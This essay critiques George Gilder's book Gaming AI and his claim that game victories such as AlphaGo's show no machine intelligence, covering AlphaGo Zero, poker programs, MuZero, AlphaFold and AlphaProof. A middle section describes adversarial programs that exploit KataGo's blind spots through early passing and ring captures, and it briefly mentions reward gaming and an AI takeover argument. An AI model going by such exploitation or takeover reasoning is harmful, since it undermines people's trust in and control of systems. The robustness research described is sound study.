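# George Gilder on games, AlphaGo and why winning them does not make a machine intelligent

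## Gilder, his book and the game victories it discusses

*Gaming AI: Why AI Can't Think but Can Transform Jobs* (2020), a short book by the American writer George Gilder, discusses the victories of computer programs over human champions at board games and the conclusions people have drawn from them. The most famous victory came in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, each trying to surround more of the board. Many observers had thought the game too subtle for computers, and some took the result as a sign that machines would eventually surpass human minds altogether. Gilder disagrees, mainly because the symbols in a game are the things themselves, while everywhere else symbols diverge from the things they represent.

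Gilder came to the subject from economics and investing. Born in New York in 1939, he wrote speeches for Republican politicians before making his name with *Wealth and Poverty* (1981), a bestselling defense of supply-side economics. He then turned to technology, with *Microcosm* (1989) on the microchip and *Telecosm* (2000) on fiber optics. In 1991 he co-founded the Discovery Institute, a think tank known chiefly for promoting intelligent design, the claim that living things show signs of deliberate design. His *Life After Google* appeared in 2018. In a conversation about the book with the Hoover Institution (2018), he argued that cloud computing had reached the physical limits of its data centers and that blockchain, the shared ledger behind bitcoin, would come next. His author page at the Claremont Review of Books, *George Gilder*, describes him as a venture capitalist and the editor-in-chief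 of the Gilder Technology Report. The summer 2026 issue of the Claremont Review of Books (2026) carries his essay "How Progress Ends."

### What the book covers

The Discovery Institute's own press released *Gaming AI*, a 56-page book, on October 19, 2020, according to its Apple Books listing. Many of the quotations from the book in circulation come from unsigned articles on Mind Matters, the institute's news site on artificial intelligence. These articles give page numbers for Gilder's words and then continue in the writer's own words, so a claim that appears beside Gilder's name is not always his.

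Gilder starts the story at Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing and other British codebreakers built machines to read German ciphers during the Second World War. Mind Matters' *Why AI Geniuses Think They Can Create True Thinking Machines* (2020) recounts how he then turns to I. J. Good, a colleague of Turing's who wrote in 1965 that an ultra-intelligent machine could design still better machines and would be "the last invention that man need ever make." Gilder's main target is the modern form of that idea, the singularity, which is the predicted point at which machines surpass human minds and go on improving themselves. He treats belief in it as a kind of religion and, on page 19, calls it the "materialist superstition" of computer science. He does not object to AI as a tool. On page 15, as quoted in Mind Matters' *If AlphaFold Is a Product of Design, Maybe Our Bodies Are Too* (2020), he calls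 DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold the most significant biotech invention since the gene-editing method CRISPR.

Gilder's wider case against the singularity draws on three founders of the theory of computing. Mats Larsson summarizes it roughly as follows in *Gilder, George*, his 2021 review of the book for Investing by the Books. Kurt Gödel proved that no system of axioms can be complete. Turing, building on Gödel, showed that a system cannot supply its own axioms and needs something outside it, which he called an oracle and Gilder equates with a human programmer. Claude Shannon defined information as surprise, and a machine that always gives the same output for the same input produces no surprises.

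The theorems are sound, but they prove less than this. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, but he did not show that human minds escape a similar limit. Turing meant his oracle as a hypothetical device for answering questions that no algorithm can settle, not as a programmer. Shannon's measure of information depends on what the receiver already expects, so a program that follows fixed rules can still surprise the people watching it.

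### Two senses of "gaming"

Games matter to *Gaming AI* because believers in the singularity use them as their main examples. The publisher's description, also on Apple Books, opens with the triumphs these believers point to, listing chess and Go before protein folding and securities trading. Gilder made the same complaint to Robert J. Marks, the engineer who directs the institute's Walter Bradley Center. He said that people who expect AI to usurp human brains "continue to cite the victory in Go, and the victory ..."

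That conversation also suggests a second sense of the title. Mind Matters' *Why Is AI a Key Battleground in Philosophy and Religion?* (2020) gives its theme as "How AI is gaming intelligence," and the next episode, a week later, was titled *Artificial Intelligence Gaming the Stock Market* (2020). To game a system is to collect its reward by exploiting the rules, without doing what the reward was for. On that reading, a Go program wins the prize that people associate with thinking without doing any thinking. The pun is an interpretation that fits Gilder's argument closely, but the podcast's wording is better evidence of how his publisher presented the book than of what he meant.

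### The matches

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, using what Quanta Magazine (2018) calls centuries of chess wisdom, which IBM's engineers had built into the machine. That approach did not work for Go for almost two more decades. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that Go has about $10^{170}$ legal positions and roughly 250 possible moves at a typical turn, far too many to check by brute force. Programmers had some success with Monte Carlo tree search, which originally meant judging a position by playing out random games from it, but their programs stalled below professional strength.

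AlphaGo got past that barrier by adding neural networks, which its makers trained first on 30 million positions from human experts' games and then by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, guided by a score; when a program practices against itself, the method is called self-play. An early version beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and the next version beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. In 2017 a stronger version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. AlphaGo then beat Ke Jie of China, the world's top-ranked player. Scientific American reported the score as 3–0.

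In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had studied no human games. It played the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee, under the time controls of the Seoul match, and won 100 games to none.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind, presented the program. It is built around a single neural network, which takes in the position of the stones and some recent history. The network outputs a probability for each possible move, **p**, and a number, *v*, that estimates who will win. Its settings are random at the start, so both outputs are initially useless.

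Before each move, the program uses the network to run a search. One simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of play into the future, at every step taking the move *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + U(s,a), \qquad U(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here *Q* is the average result of the simulations that have already gone through that move from position *s*, *P* is the probability the network gave it, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. The second term favors moves with a high probability and few visits. It shrinks as visits increase, so the search keeps returning to a move only if its results are good. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates that position once, and the program uses the evaluation to update the averages along the path. After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program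 picks a move and is more likely to choose one that the search visited often.

The game goes on in this way until both sides pass, one resigns or the game hits a length limit. The rules then determine the winner, which the researchers write as *z* = +1 or −1. Every position from the game becomes a training example, along with the search's preferences (**π**) and the eventual result. The training adjusts the network's settings θ to reduce the quantity

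$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalizes wrong forecasts of the winner, the second penalizes move probabilities that differ from those the search produced, and the last keeps the settings from growing too large. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, their announcement for general readers, write that the program "becomes its own teacher." This works because searching usually finds better moves than the network would alone. The network learns to choose immediately the moves that previously took 1,600 simulations to find, so the next round of searching starts with a better network.

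AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version that beat Lee, which had taken months to train. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games, and the resulting program beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences and later chose previously unknown variations over them. It was late to learn the "ladder," a capturing pattern that human beginners meet almost immediately.

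The program did start with one piece of knowledge, the rules. Its search used them to determine exactly which position would follow from each move and who had won. Few problems outside games have rules this exact, so Gilder's argument has some force even against a program that had no human teacher.

### Where Gilder's account goes wrong

Mind Matters' *Are Computers That Win at Chess Smarter Than Geniuses?* cites page 11 of the book when it says that AlphaGo Zero used a "generic adversarial program" and played itself billions of times. The article quotes only the first phrase and gives the number of games in its own words, so the mistaken "billions" may be the unsigned writer's alone.

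It is wrong in any case. The run that led to the 100–0 result took 4.9 million games, and even the 40-day run took less than a thirtieth of a billion. "Generic adversarial program" is harder to call false, since the method is fairly general and the program does play an opponent. But DeepMind's researchers don't use the term, and it sounds like a garbled memory of "generative adversarial network," a different technique in which one network produces imitations and another tries to detect them. AlphaGo Zero has one network, which plays both sides.

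Gilder's explanation of why the machines win matters more to the argument. In the podcast he said that a computer conducting Go games "at billions of cycles a second" can obviously outperform any human being. That is an ordinary processor speed, and computers ran at it for years while still losing to professionals. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds, which means it searched about 4,000 positions a second. Gilder also described players moving stones across the board, but in Go a stone stays where the player puts it unless the opponent captures it.

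Silver and colleagues tested the trained network without any search, having it play the move it rated highest each time. It scored 3,055 on the Elo scale, a measure of playing strength on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The version that beat the professional Fan Hui, with its search running on 176 graphics chips, scored only slightly higher, at 3,144. The full AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, so search clearly added a great deal, but that search relied on a learned sense of which moves and positions were good. Raw speed does not account for that sense, whether or not it should be called understanding.

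Gilder also compares the players' energy use on page 24, in a passage that Mind Matters quotes. He writes that the human player runs on twelve to fourteen watts, while the computer draws on "the gigawatt clouds of Google data centers around the globe." This cannot be right for chess, because Deep Blue was an IBM machine that played before Google existed, and it is a large exaggeration for Go. A chart in Silver and Hassabis gives a figure of about 10,000 watts, a hundred-thousandth of a gigawatt, for the chips in the AlphaGo version that beat Lee. AlphaGo Zero played on one machine with four of Google's specialized chips.

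Training took far more computing than playing did. Assuming about 200 moves a game, 4.9 million games at 0.4 seconds a move would take one machine about twelve years. DeepMind finished in three days, which implies about 1,500 machines working at once. Even so, at a kilowatt or two each, they would have drawn only a few megawatts. The comparison still holds in a weaker form, since on these figures the program that beat Lee used at least 700 times as much power as Gilder allows for Lee's brain.

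### The effect on China

Gilder also treats the matches as a political event. He writes on page 9 that Go began as a test of intellect and strategy for Chinese gentlemen and diplomats and later became a national cult in Japan. That history helps explain the reaction he describes on page 13. Few Americans noticed Lee Sedol's defeat, but 280 million Chinese watched it and saw "an alien system defeating an Asian man" at an Asian game. He adds that less than two months after Ke Jie lost in 2017, the Chinese government launched a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and that within a year Chinese venture capitalists had overtaken American ones in AI funding.

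Gilder takes the story of the public reaction from *AI Superpowers*, by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's business in China. The Computer History Museum's *AI and Play, Part 2* also says the defeats spurred China to invest billions, but it too relies on Lee, who called them a "Sputnik moment" after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. The two accounts are therefore not independent, and Lee, as an investor in Chinese AI companies, had a stake in the story. The timing also raises doubt, because two months is very little time to write a national strategy from nothing. It seems more likely that Ke Jie's defeat made officials' existing plan more urgent and drew attention to it.

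## Gilder's argument that in a game the map is the territory

Gilder discounts the game victories because of a claim about symbols. He makes it in short passages on pages 36–37 and 50–51 of *Gaming AI*, and more plainly in his 2020 podcast conversation with Marks. He does not number his steps, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. In Go, the stones "are at once symbols and objects," so a computer that has the symbols has the whole game.
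2. A fast enough computer will therefore outperform any human player.
3. Outside games, symbols and objects are "only roughly correlated," and human minds have to apply the symbols to reality.
4. Victories in games are therefore no evidence that machines can think or will replace human minds.
5. AI poses no threat to the human mind.

The quoted phrases come from the book, as quoted by Mind Matters, and the point about speed comes from the site's transcript of the podcast. Gilder sums up his argument by saying that in a game the map is the territory, meaning that the description and the thing it describes are the same. People also often call Go a closed world, because stated rules fix every object, legal move and result. Mind Matters' *Why AI Chess Champs Are Not Taking Over the World* (2021) uses that wording in its subheading, but it does not appear in the passages of Gilder's that the site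 quotes. Gilder himself calls Go "deterministic and ergodic," and the word "ergodic" causes a problem later in the argument.

### Symbol, object and interpretant

The theory behind the first and third steps comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), who held that meaning involves a symbol, an object and an interpretant that links them. Mind Matters' *Why AI Geniuses Haven’t Created True Thinking Machines* (2020) illustrates this with someone who looks at a carton of eggs and thinks "12." The eggs are the object and "12" is the symbol, but neither contains the other, so something has to connect them.

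The unsigned article calls the person looking at the eggs the interpretant. Peirce generally used the word for the understanding that a symbol produces, not for the person who has it. The difference matters because a machine is obviously not a person, but Gilder also assumes that nothing inside a machine could connect a symbol to what it stands for, which is an open question.

On page 38 Gilder also complains that AI "converges on a single interpretation" of past data, whereas people interpret the world separately and correct one another's mistakes. This is a good economist's point, since a single widely used model can repeat the same error everywhere. But it would apply equally to a human authority whose opinions everyone copied, so it does not show that machines cannot think.

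Go fits the first step well. A stone on a screen is as much a stone as one made of slate, because only its color, its place and the rules matter. When AlphaGo Zero stored a position, it had the position itself, not a picture of one. But according to a review in The Independent Review, the journal of the Independent Institute, Gilder argues on page 36 that no arrangement of stones means anything physically, and that only an interpretant can make it a win or a loss. If so, Go needs an interpretant too and is not an exception to Peirce's rule. Gilder could answer that the programmers supplied the interpretation in advance when they coded the rules. That is true, but programmers can do the same for any task whose success they know how to specify.

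### Speed

The second step is the weakest. In a 2018 Forbes interview, which Mind Matters excerpts, Gilder said that Google's program could play more games of Go in a minute than humanity had played in all of history. He called this "the same intelligence just accelerated to terahertz speeds." In its first training run, AlphaGo Zero played only about 1,100 games a minute across all its machines. People have played Go for thousands of years, so his claim is far from true.

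Even the speed he imagined would not have been enough, because Go has far too many positions for any computer to check all of them. A program can simulate the game perfectly because the symbols are identical to their objects, but it still needs a way to judge which moves are good.

A fast computer and a perfect map are evidently not enough for a machine to master every game. In Nim, players take turns removing matchsticks from rows, and whoever cannot move loses. The symbols are the objects, as they are in Go, and the rules are far simpler. There is a complete strategy for winning, which is to write the size of each row in binary and leave the opponent a position in which every column of digits contains an even number of ones. Yet the Ars Technica article *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* describes research in the journal Machine Learning that found a category of games, including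 Nim, where AlphaGo's training method fails.

### Two of the six assumptions

Gilder's third step, about the world outside games, draws on a list on page 50 of six assumptions that he ascribes to believers in the singularity. *Artifical Intelligence and Future of Human Jobs* (Kadykalo, 2021), a review from Lviv Polytechnic in Ukraine, reproduces the list in full. The Modeling Assumption is that a computer can deterministically model a brain, and the Big Data Assumption is that larger datasets are always better. The Locality Assumption is that people respond only to the physical forces acting on them at that moment, and the Digital Time Assumption is that time is objective and advances in discrete steps. Gilder's argument about games depends on the other two, Binary Reality and Ergodicity.

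The Binary Reality Assumption is that "reliable links exist between maps and territories, computational symbols, and their objects." Gilder is right that such links are imperfect. His example, as Kadykalo recounts it, is the self-driving car, which cannot trust a map made in the past because today there may be fog, ice or an animal in the road. He discusses two solutions: better sensors or, as he says the Chinese are trying, changing the roads to suit the cars. Both are engineering solutions that would narrow the gap between map and territory without adding a human mind, which suggests that the gap is a matter of degree. It also suggests that AI's builders need not assume the links are already reliable, only that they can check and improve them.

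Mind Matters' *Maps Are Not Territories and Reality Needn’t Follow Our Rules* quotes the Ergodicity Assumption as "in the world, the same inputs always produce the same outputs." This defines determinism, which is a different property from ergodicity. In mathematics, a process is ergodic if its average over a long time equals its average over all possible cases.

Take a bent coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and let $X_i$ be 1 if toss $i$ comes up heads and 0 if it comes up tails. As the number of tosses $n$ grows,

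$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i \;\longrightarrow\; 0.6 = \mathbb{E}[X].$$

The left side is the average over time for one coin. The right side is the average over all possible cases, which you could estimate by tossing a million identical coins once each. The two averages are equal, so the process is ergodic, even though the same toss can give heads one time and tails the next.

A process can also be non-ergodic when nothing random happens after the first step. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins, and you draw one and toss it forever. Once you have the coin, every toss is determined. But your long-run share of heads will be either 1 or 0, while the average across the bag is one half, so the process is not ergodic.

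This matters because most machine learning does not assume determinism. It uses probabilities, as AlphaGo Zero did when it rated its possible moves. A more serious worry is that the probabilities may change, so that a program trained on the past learns averages that no longer hold. Marks comes closer to this in Mind Matters' *Faster Computers Lead to More Wealth, Right?* (2020), when he says that a program would need ergodicity to beat the stock market. If Gilder means that the world changes too quickly for a machine to learn it, he has a reasonable point, but the claim about inputs and outputs is a poor way to make it.

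### Poker

Poker shows how little machines' victories at games depend on determinism. Shuffling brings in chance and players hide their cards, so the same hand played the same way can win today and lose tomorrow. The game is also enormous, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) puts two-player, no-limit Texas hold'em at more than $6 \times 10^{161}$ information sets. Each information set is a distinct state of what one player knows when it is time to act.

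Programs still beat professionals at poker. According to *SpinGPT* (2025), Libratus defeated some of the world's top players in 2017 and Pluribus won at six-player poker in 2019, though one top professional finished about even against Pluribus. Libratus's match lasted 20 days and 120,000 hands and had a prize pool of $200,000, according to *Learning to Play* (2026).

Libratus used a technique called counterfactual regret minimization. The program plays against itself and, at each decision, works out how much better it would have done with each of the other actions. It keeps a running total of this regret, $R(a)$, for every action $a$, and next time it chooses each action with probability

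$$p(a) = \frac{\max(R(a),0)}{\sum_b \max(R(b),0)}.$$

If no action has positive regret, the algorithm picks one at random. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of the strategies it has used approaches an equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can beat in the long run. In poker this means varying its bets, sometimes betting heavily on a weak hand, so that opponents learn little about its cards. During the match Libratus also tracked which bet sizes the professionals used most each day.

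None of this refutes the claim that symbols and objects coincide in games. Mind Matters' unsigned commentary rightly includes poker among the games in which the map is the territory, since a digital ace is an ace and the rules list every hand an opponent could hold. But the site also confuses this claim with a separate one about hidden information. Its 2021 article quotes Noam Brown, one of Libratus's two creators, saying that most strategic interactions in the real world involve hidden information, and then presents Gilder's point as another way of saying so. A game can have hidden information even when its symbols and objects coincide, as in poker, which Libratus had already won.

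### A stronger version of the argument

Gilder's argument is stronger if it replaces speed and determinism with four properties that games share: the symbols are the objects, the rules are known, the score is exact, and practice games are unlimited and easy to generate. AlphaGo Zero's training depended on all four. Poker has them too, even though it involves chance and hidden cards.

The same 2021 article quotes a 2018 report in Quanta Magazine on robots that learned basic physics in simulation. The simulations left out details of how surfaces touch, so the robots still needed real-world practice for tasks like screwing on a bottle cap. This is a good example of what Gilder means by maps and territories diverging, because a program can master a simulator and still fail at the job.

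The stronger version of the argument explains more than the original but supports a weaker conclusion. It predicts where machines will have difficulty learning, but it does not show that a machine could never think, because the four properties come in degrees and people can often supply what is missing by building a better simulator or finding a more exact way to score success. If machines succeeded in areas that lack several of the properties, that would count against the argument.

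### Simple strategies that beat superhuman programs

Even with all four properties, a program's mastery can be brittle. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. They trained an adversary program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. During its search, the adversary could consult KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

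The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of its games against a version playing without search. After the researchers blocked that tactic, another adversary learned a better one, which was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often did not show that it was losing until one move before the capture.

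This adversary won 97% of its games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations a move, enough for KataGo to play well above the best human level. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million simulations a move, which would take over an hour per move even on high-end home hardware. The adversary played Go badly enough that amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the ring strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

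The researcher even won after giving the bot an enormous head start of nine handicap stones. In ordinary play the machine is stronger. In 2026 the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo won two games out of three against KataGo, but with a two-stone handicap in his favor, which Frank Lantz describes as roughly equal to one extra move.

KataGo's developers began repairs in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with these rings. The original adversary soon lost all 50 games against an updated version running only 32 simulations a move. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version running 4,096 simulations a move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three kinds of repair in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), training a new attacker against each.

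| Repair | Attacker's win rate | Defender's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023 version) | 91% | 512 |
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024 version) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defense | 81% | 512 |
| A different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

The repairs did help. The attacker that won 81% of its games against the third defender won only 4% when that defender had 4,096 simulations, although a different attacker still won 42% of its games at 65,536 simulations. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, which people easily learn to recognize. The 91% result came from a new trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones and then could not legally recapture, because Go forbids repeating an earlier position of the whole board. Under that rule, whether a move is legal can depend on earlier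 positions in the game, so Gilder is not quite right that a given arrangement of stones "will always produce the same results."

Mind Matters' *The Game-Playing AI Does Not Always Win, It Turns Out* (2022) presents the early attacks as support for Gilder because the weakness "wasn't on the map." But the weakness was on the map, since every move was legal and KataGo had the exact rules. The error was in KataGo's estimate of who was winning, which is itself a symbol for something else and became wrong even inside a game. This fits poorly with Gilder's explanation of why machines win. It does favor his conclusion, because a program that can beat any professional but miss a danger that beginners can learn to see doesn't understand Go as people do. It may still understand Go in some other way, since people have strange blind spots too.

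Go may also be an unusually bad case, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that the methods used in poker, which aim directly at strategies no opponent can exploit, might be more robust, though they are hard to apply to a game as large as Go. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) found self-taught programs brittle in small versions of poker too, but the attacker in that study removed some of the program's available actions, which is closer to changing the rules than to outplaying the program.

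### From "cannot think" to "no threat"

Gilder ends by claiming, on page 53, that the human brain remains the best analog computer and that "AI poses no threat to it whatsoever." In Mind Matters' *Has the Singularity Been Called Off?* he extends this to jobs. The conclusion that AI poses no threat follows if "threat" means only that machines will become minds and make ours obsolete, but not if it means that they will cause harm. Gilder dismisses that worry too. In the 2018 interview he described a conference at Asilomar, where Google researchers had warned about the dangers of AI, as "a kind of intellectual nervous breakdown."

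By Gilder's own account of automated trading, programs that do not think are already harming people. He told Marks that computers now make half of all trades without any knowledge of the companies involved, and that they profit by getting in ahead of slower human traders. He called this "an abuse of artificial intelligence" and said it should be illegal. The site's editors add the example of the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell more than 1,000 points in ten minutes. A human trader pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders, so the computers were not acting alone, but nobody could stop the fall right away.

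A system can cause harm as long as it is effective at something and people fail to stop it in time. The forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* makes this point with the leading chess program, which easily beats every human player yet misjudges some positions that a novice can read correctly. The post also suggests that an AI with similar gaps could take over the world. Gilder objects to exactly this kind of inference from a game to the world, so the chess example shows only that a system can be overwhelmingly strong and still have blind spots. The attacks on KataGo offer limited comfort, because researchers found its weaknesses by playing a frozen copy over and over, and people facing a dangerous system might not get that chance.

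Gilder later gave a narrower answer than "no threat whatsoever." In an article by the journalist Vish Gain, quoted by Mind Matters, he said the threat is that "people worship it and defer to it." This is more plausible, and it fits his view of AI as a tool, since people can rely too much on a tool that understands nothing.

### Reviews of the book

Kadykalo praised the book's "well-organized arguments." The Independent Review's reviewer called the arguments "tight and thought-provoking" and the prose smooth, but complained that Gilder raises deep topics in one sentence and drops them in the next. For example, Gilder uses the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's theory of creativity to argue that computers cannot be creative, but does not explain why the theory implies this.

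The same reviewer thought the dispute depended on whether human minds are products of material forces alone. If they are, machines with general intelligence are possible in principle, though they may be far off. Gilder says human minds are not, and told Marks that people are "created in the image of their Creator." That belief is a reason to reject the singularity regardless of how Go works, but readers who don't share it will need more than the distinction between a Go stone and a symbol that stands for something else.

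## Two rival readings of the game victories

In October 2019, a year before *Gaming AI* came out, Gilder hosted a technology conference called COSM. Ray Kurzweil, a director of engineering at Google and the best-known believer in the singularity, spoke there and cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his view. He said the program was "not given any information about Go" and had defeated every human after three days. COSM's *Tech pioneer Ray Kurzweil*, a report of the talk that first ran in Mind Matters, also quotes his conclusion about what machines will be able to do: "Every human skill falls into these categories."

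The example is wrong on both counts, because AlphaGo Zero had the rules of Go and its opponents in DeepMind's published results were other programs. Even if the example were correct, one board game could not support a claim about every human skill. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, makes a better case that game victories matter outside games.

### Games as a training ground

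Hassabis was a chess prodigy and video game designer before he became an AI researcher. In Kahn's *Know when to fold ’em* (2020), he says games are "just a training ground" for creating new knowledge. On this reading, the match in Seoul matters mainly for the winning method, which people can then apply to other problems.

Hassabis makes his case most fully in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a conversation in the journal Daedalus with Manyika, a senior colleague at Google. An average protein could in principle fold into about $10^{300}$ shapes, too many for any computer to try. Hassabis argues that a trained network can narrow the search to plausible shapes, as it does with moves in Go.

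He says DeepMind looks for problems that involve a huge number of combinations and have a clear objective, such as winning a game or finding the arrangement of a molecule with the least free energy. There should also be enough data to learn from, or a simulator that can produce more. He thinks many problems fit these criteria.

This list is close to the four properties that make games easy to learn, but it does not require the symbols to be the objects. Hassabis thinks a large enough set of measurements can replace a perfect map, and this is where he and Gilder disagree. His optimism rests on a conjecture that most things in nature, from cells to planetary orbits, have a stable structure that a network can learn. That seems more promising for molecules than for stock markets, where traders change their behavior as soon as somebody finds a pattern.

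### MuZero

Transfer means carrying a skill or a training method over from one kind of task to another. AlphaGo's successors mostly transferred the method. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) recounts that AlphaZero used a single algorithm for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. But a network trained on Go could not play chess, so DeepMind had to train a new one.

The next program, MuZero, did without the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions:

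$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (\mathbf{p}^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

The first function, *h*, turns the program's observations so far, such as recent board positions, into a set of numbers, $s^0$. The second, *g*, takes those numbers and a possible move *a*, and predicts the immediate reward *r* and a new set of numbers. The third, *f*, produces move probabilities **p** and a forecast of the result, *v*, much as AlphaGo Zero's network did. To look ahead, MuZero applies *g* repeatedly and searches through the sets of numbers it predicts, instead of positions generated from the rules. Training adjusts all three functions together to bring their predictions closer to the actual rewards and results and the moves that the search preferred.

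MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. In Go, searching with its learned model worked as well as searching with the exact rules, even at ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training. MuZero also set records on a standard benchmark of 57 Atari games, but extra searching soon stopped helping there, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate.

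This result is awkward for Gilder. The numbers inside MuZero need not correspond to stones or to the true position, because the researchers required only that they lead to good predictions. The program therefore plans with a map that is not the territory, and it still plays at a superhuman level. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, saw this as a step toward the real world, where "no-one tells us its rule-book," he said in The Independent's *Google DeepMind unveils AI that can master chess*.

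But MuZero still worked in a closed world. It received the legal moves in the actual position and the result of each finished game. Practice was also easy to generate, and MuZero trained on 20 billion frames for each Atari game, equal to more than ten years of continuous play. The published version did not model chance, and Schrittwieser and colleagues note that their method does not directly address games like poker.

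### AlphaFold

AlphaFold's task is much further removed from board games. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts that shape from the order of the amino acids. CASP, a contest held every two years, tests such programs on structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published.

In the 2020 contest, the second version of AlphaFold had a median score of 92 out of 100, and 87 on the hardest proteins. According to Kahn, the organizers consider a score of 90 equivalent to laboratory methods. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) gives AlphaFold's median error for a protein's backbone as 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entry had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

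The project did grow out of the Go match. Kahn describes Hassabis walking through Seoul with Silver that week and telling him that they could now solve protein folding. The team first wanted to use reinforcement learning, as it had for Go, but this proved difficult, partly because, in Hassabis's words, "protein folding is not a two-player game."

DeepMind switched to supervised learning, in which a network learns to match known inputs to known outputs. It trained AlphaFold on structures that biologists had worked out over decades, about 150,000 of them by Hassabis's count. Jumper and colleagues also used a trained network to predict the shapes of about 350,000 other proteins, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and trained a new network on these and the real structures together. This is the closest AlphaFold came to learning from its own output, but it was not self-play,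 because there was no opponent and no rule for deciding a winner.

DeepMind also hired John Jumper, a specialist in simulating proteins, and built physical and biological knowledge into the network's design. It brought a team and its tools from Go to biology, but not the Go-playing program itself.

### Gilder's view of AlphaFold

Gilder admired AlphaFold before its best result. On page 15, as quoted by Mind Matters, he writes that DeepMind went from "the unaided human level" of two or three correct structures out of forty to about thirty-three. He dates this to 2019, but the contest took place in 2018, and his figures do not match its results. Kahn reports that AlphaFold had the best score on 25 of the 43 hardest proteins and that the runner-up had the best score on three, which may be the source of Gilder's "two or three." But the best prediction can still be wrong, and AlphaFold matched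 laboratory accuracy on only about three of 104 proteins that year. Its rivals also used software, so their results did not show an unaided human level. The 2020 results, which came out six weeks after the book, made his praise look more deserved.

Gilder regards AlphaFold, like AI in general, as a tool that people use. He is right that people chose the problem, measured the structures and decide what to do with the predictions. But this shows at most that AlphaFold does not think, and Hassabis's claim about transfer does not depend on whether it thinks.

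Proteins also test Gilder's argument by his own distinction between symbol and object. The string of letters that represents a protein is different from the folded molecule, and AlphaFold learned to predict the molecule's shape from the letters. Andrei Lupas, a biologist at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen, had puzzled over part of one protein for almost a decade. With AlphaFold's prediction as a guide, he found the structure in his X-ray data within half an hour.

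Gilder's best reply would be that biologists had already linked the symbols to the objects by measuring protein structures one at a time. That explains why AlphaFold needed the biologists. But AlphaFold then made the link for proteins that nobody had measured, so people who supply the link at the start do not have to supply it again for every new case.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof is a clearer case of the Go method applied outside Go. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), Hassabis calls it the "most direct descendant" of AlphaGo's architecture. It combines language models with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search, and it proves statements in a formal language exact enough for a computer to check every step. Proving a theorem this way resembles a game in which a position is what remains to be proved, a move is a step of reasoning, and a win is a complete proof that the checker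 accepts.

In 2024 AlphaProof and a companion program, AlphaGeometry 2, together became the first AI system to reach a medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. Their score was at the silver-medal level. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published the method in Nature in November 2025, after a later DeepMind model had reached the gold-medal standard. AI systems have since worked on research mathematics too.

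Proofs have uses outside any game, but formal mathematics has rules and a score as exact as those of Go. The case for transfer is therefore incomplete, because none of MuZero, AlphaProof and AlphaFold shows a program learning by self-play to succeed in the open world. MuZero was not given the rules, but it still played games. AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's training method to formal mathematics, which is nearly as closed as Go. AlphaFold dealt with the physical world, but DeepMind built it without self-play.

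### Exact goals and free practice

On the second reading, we should expect this. Machines master games because games have exact goals and allow nearly unlimited practice. Present methods have trouble where those conditions are missing, but later methods may not.

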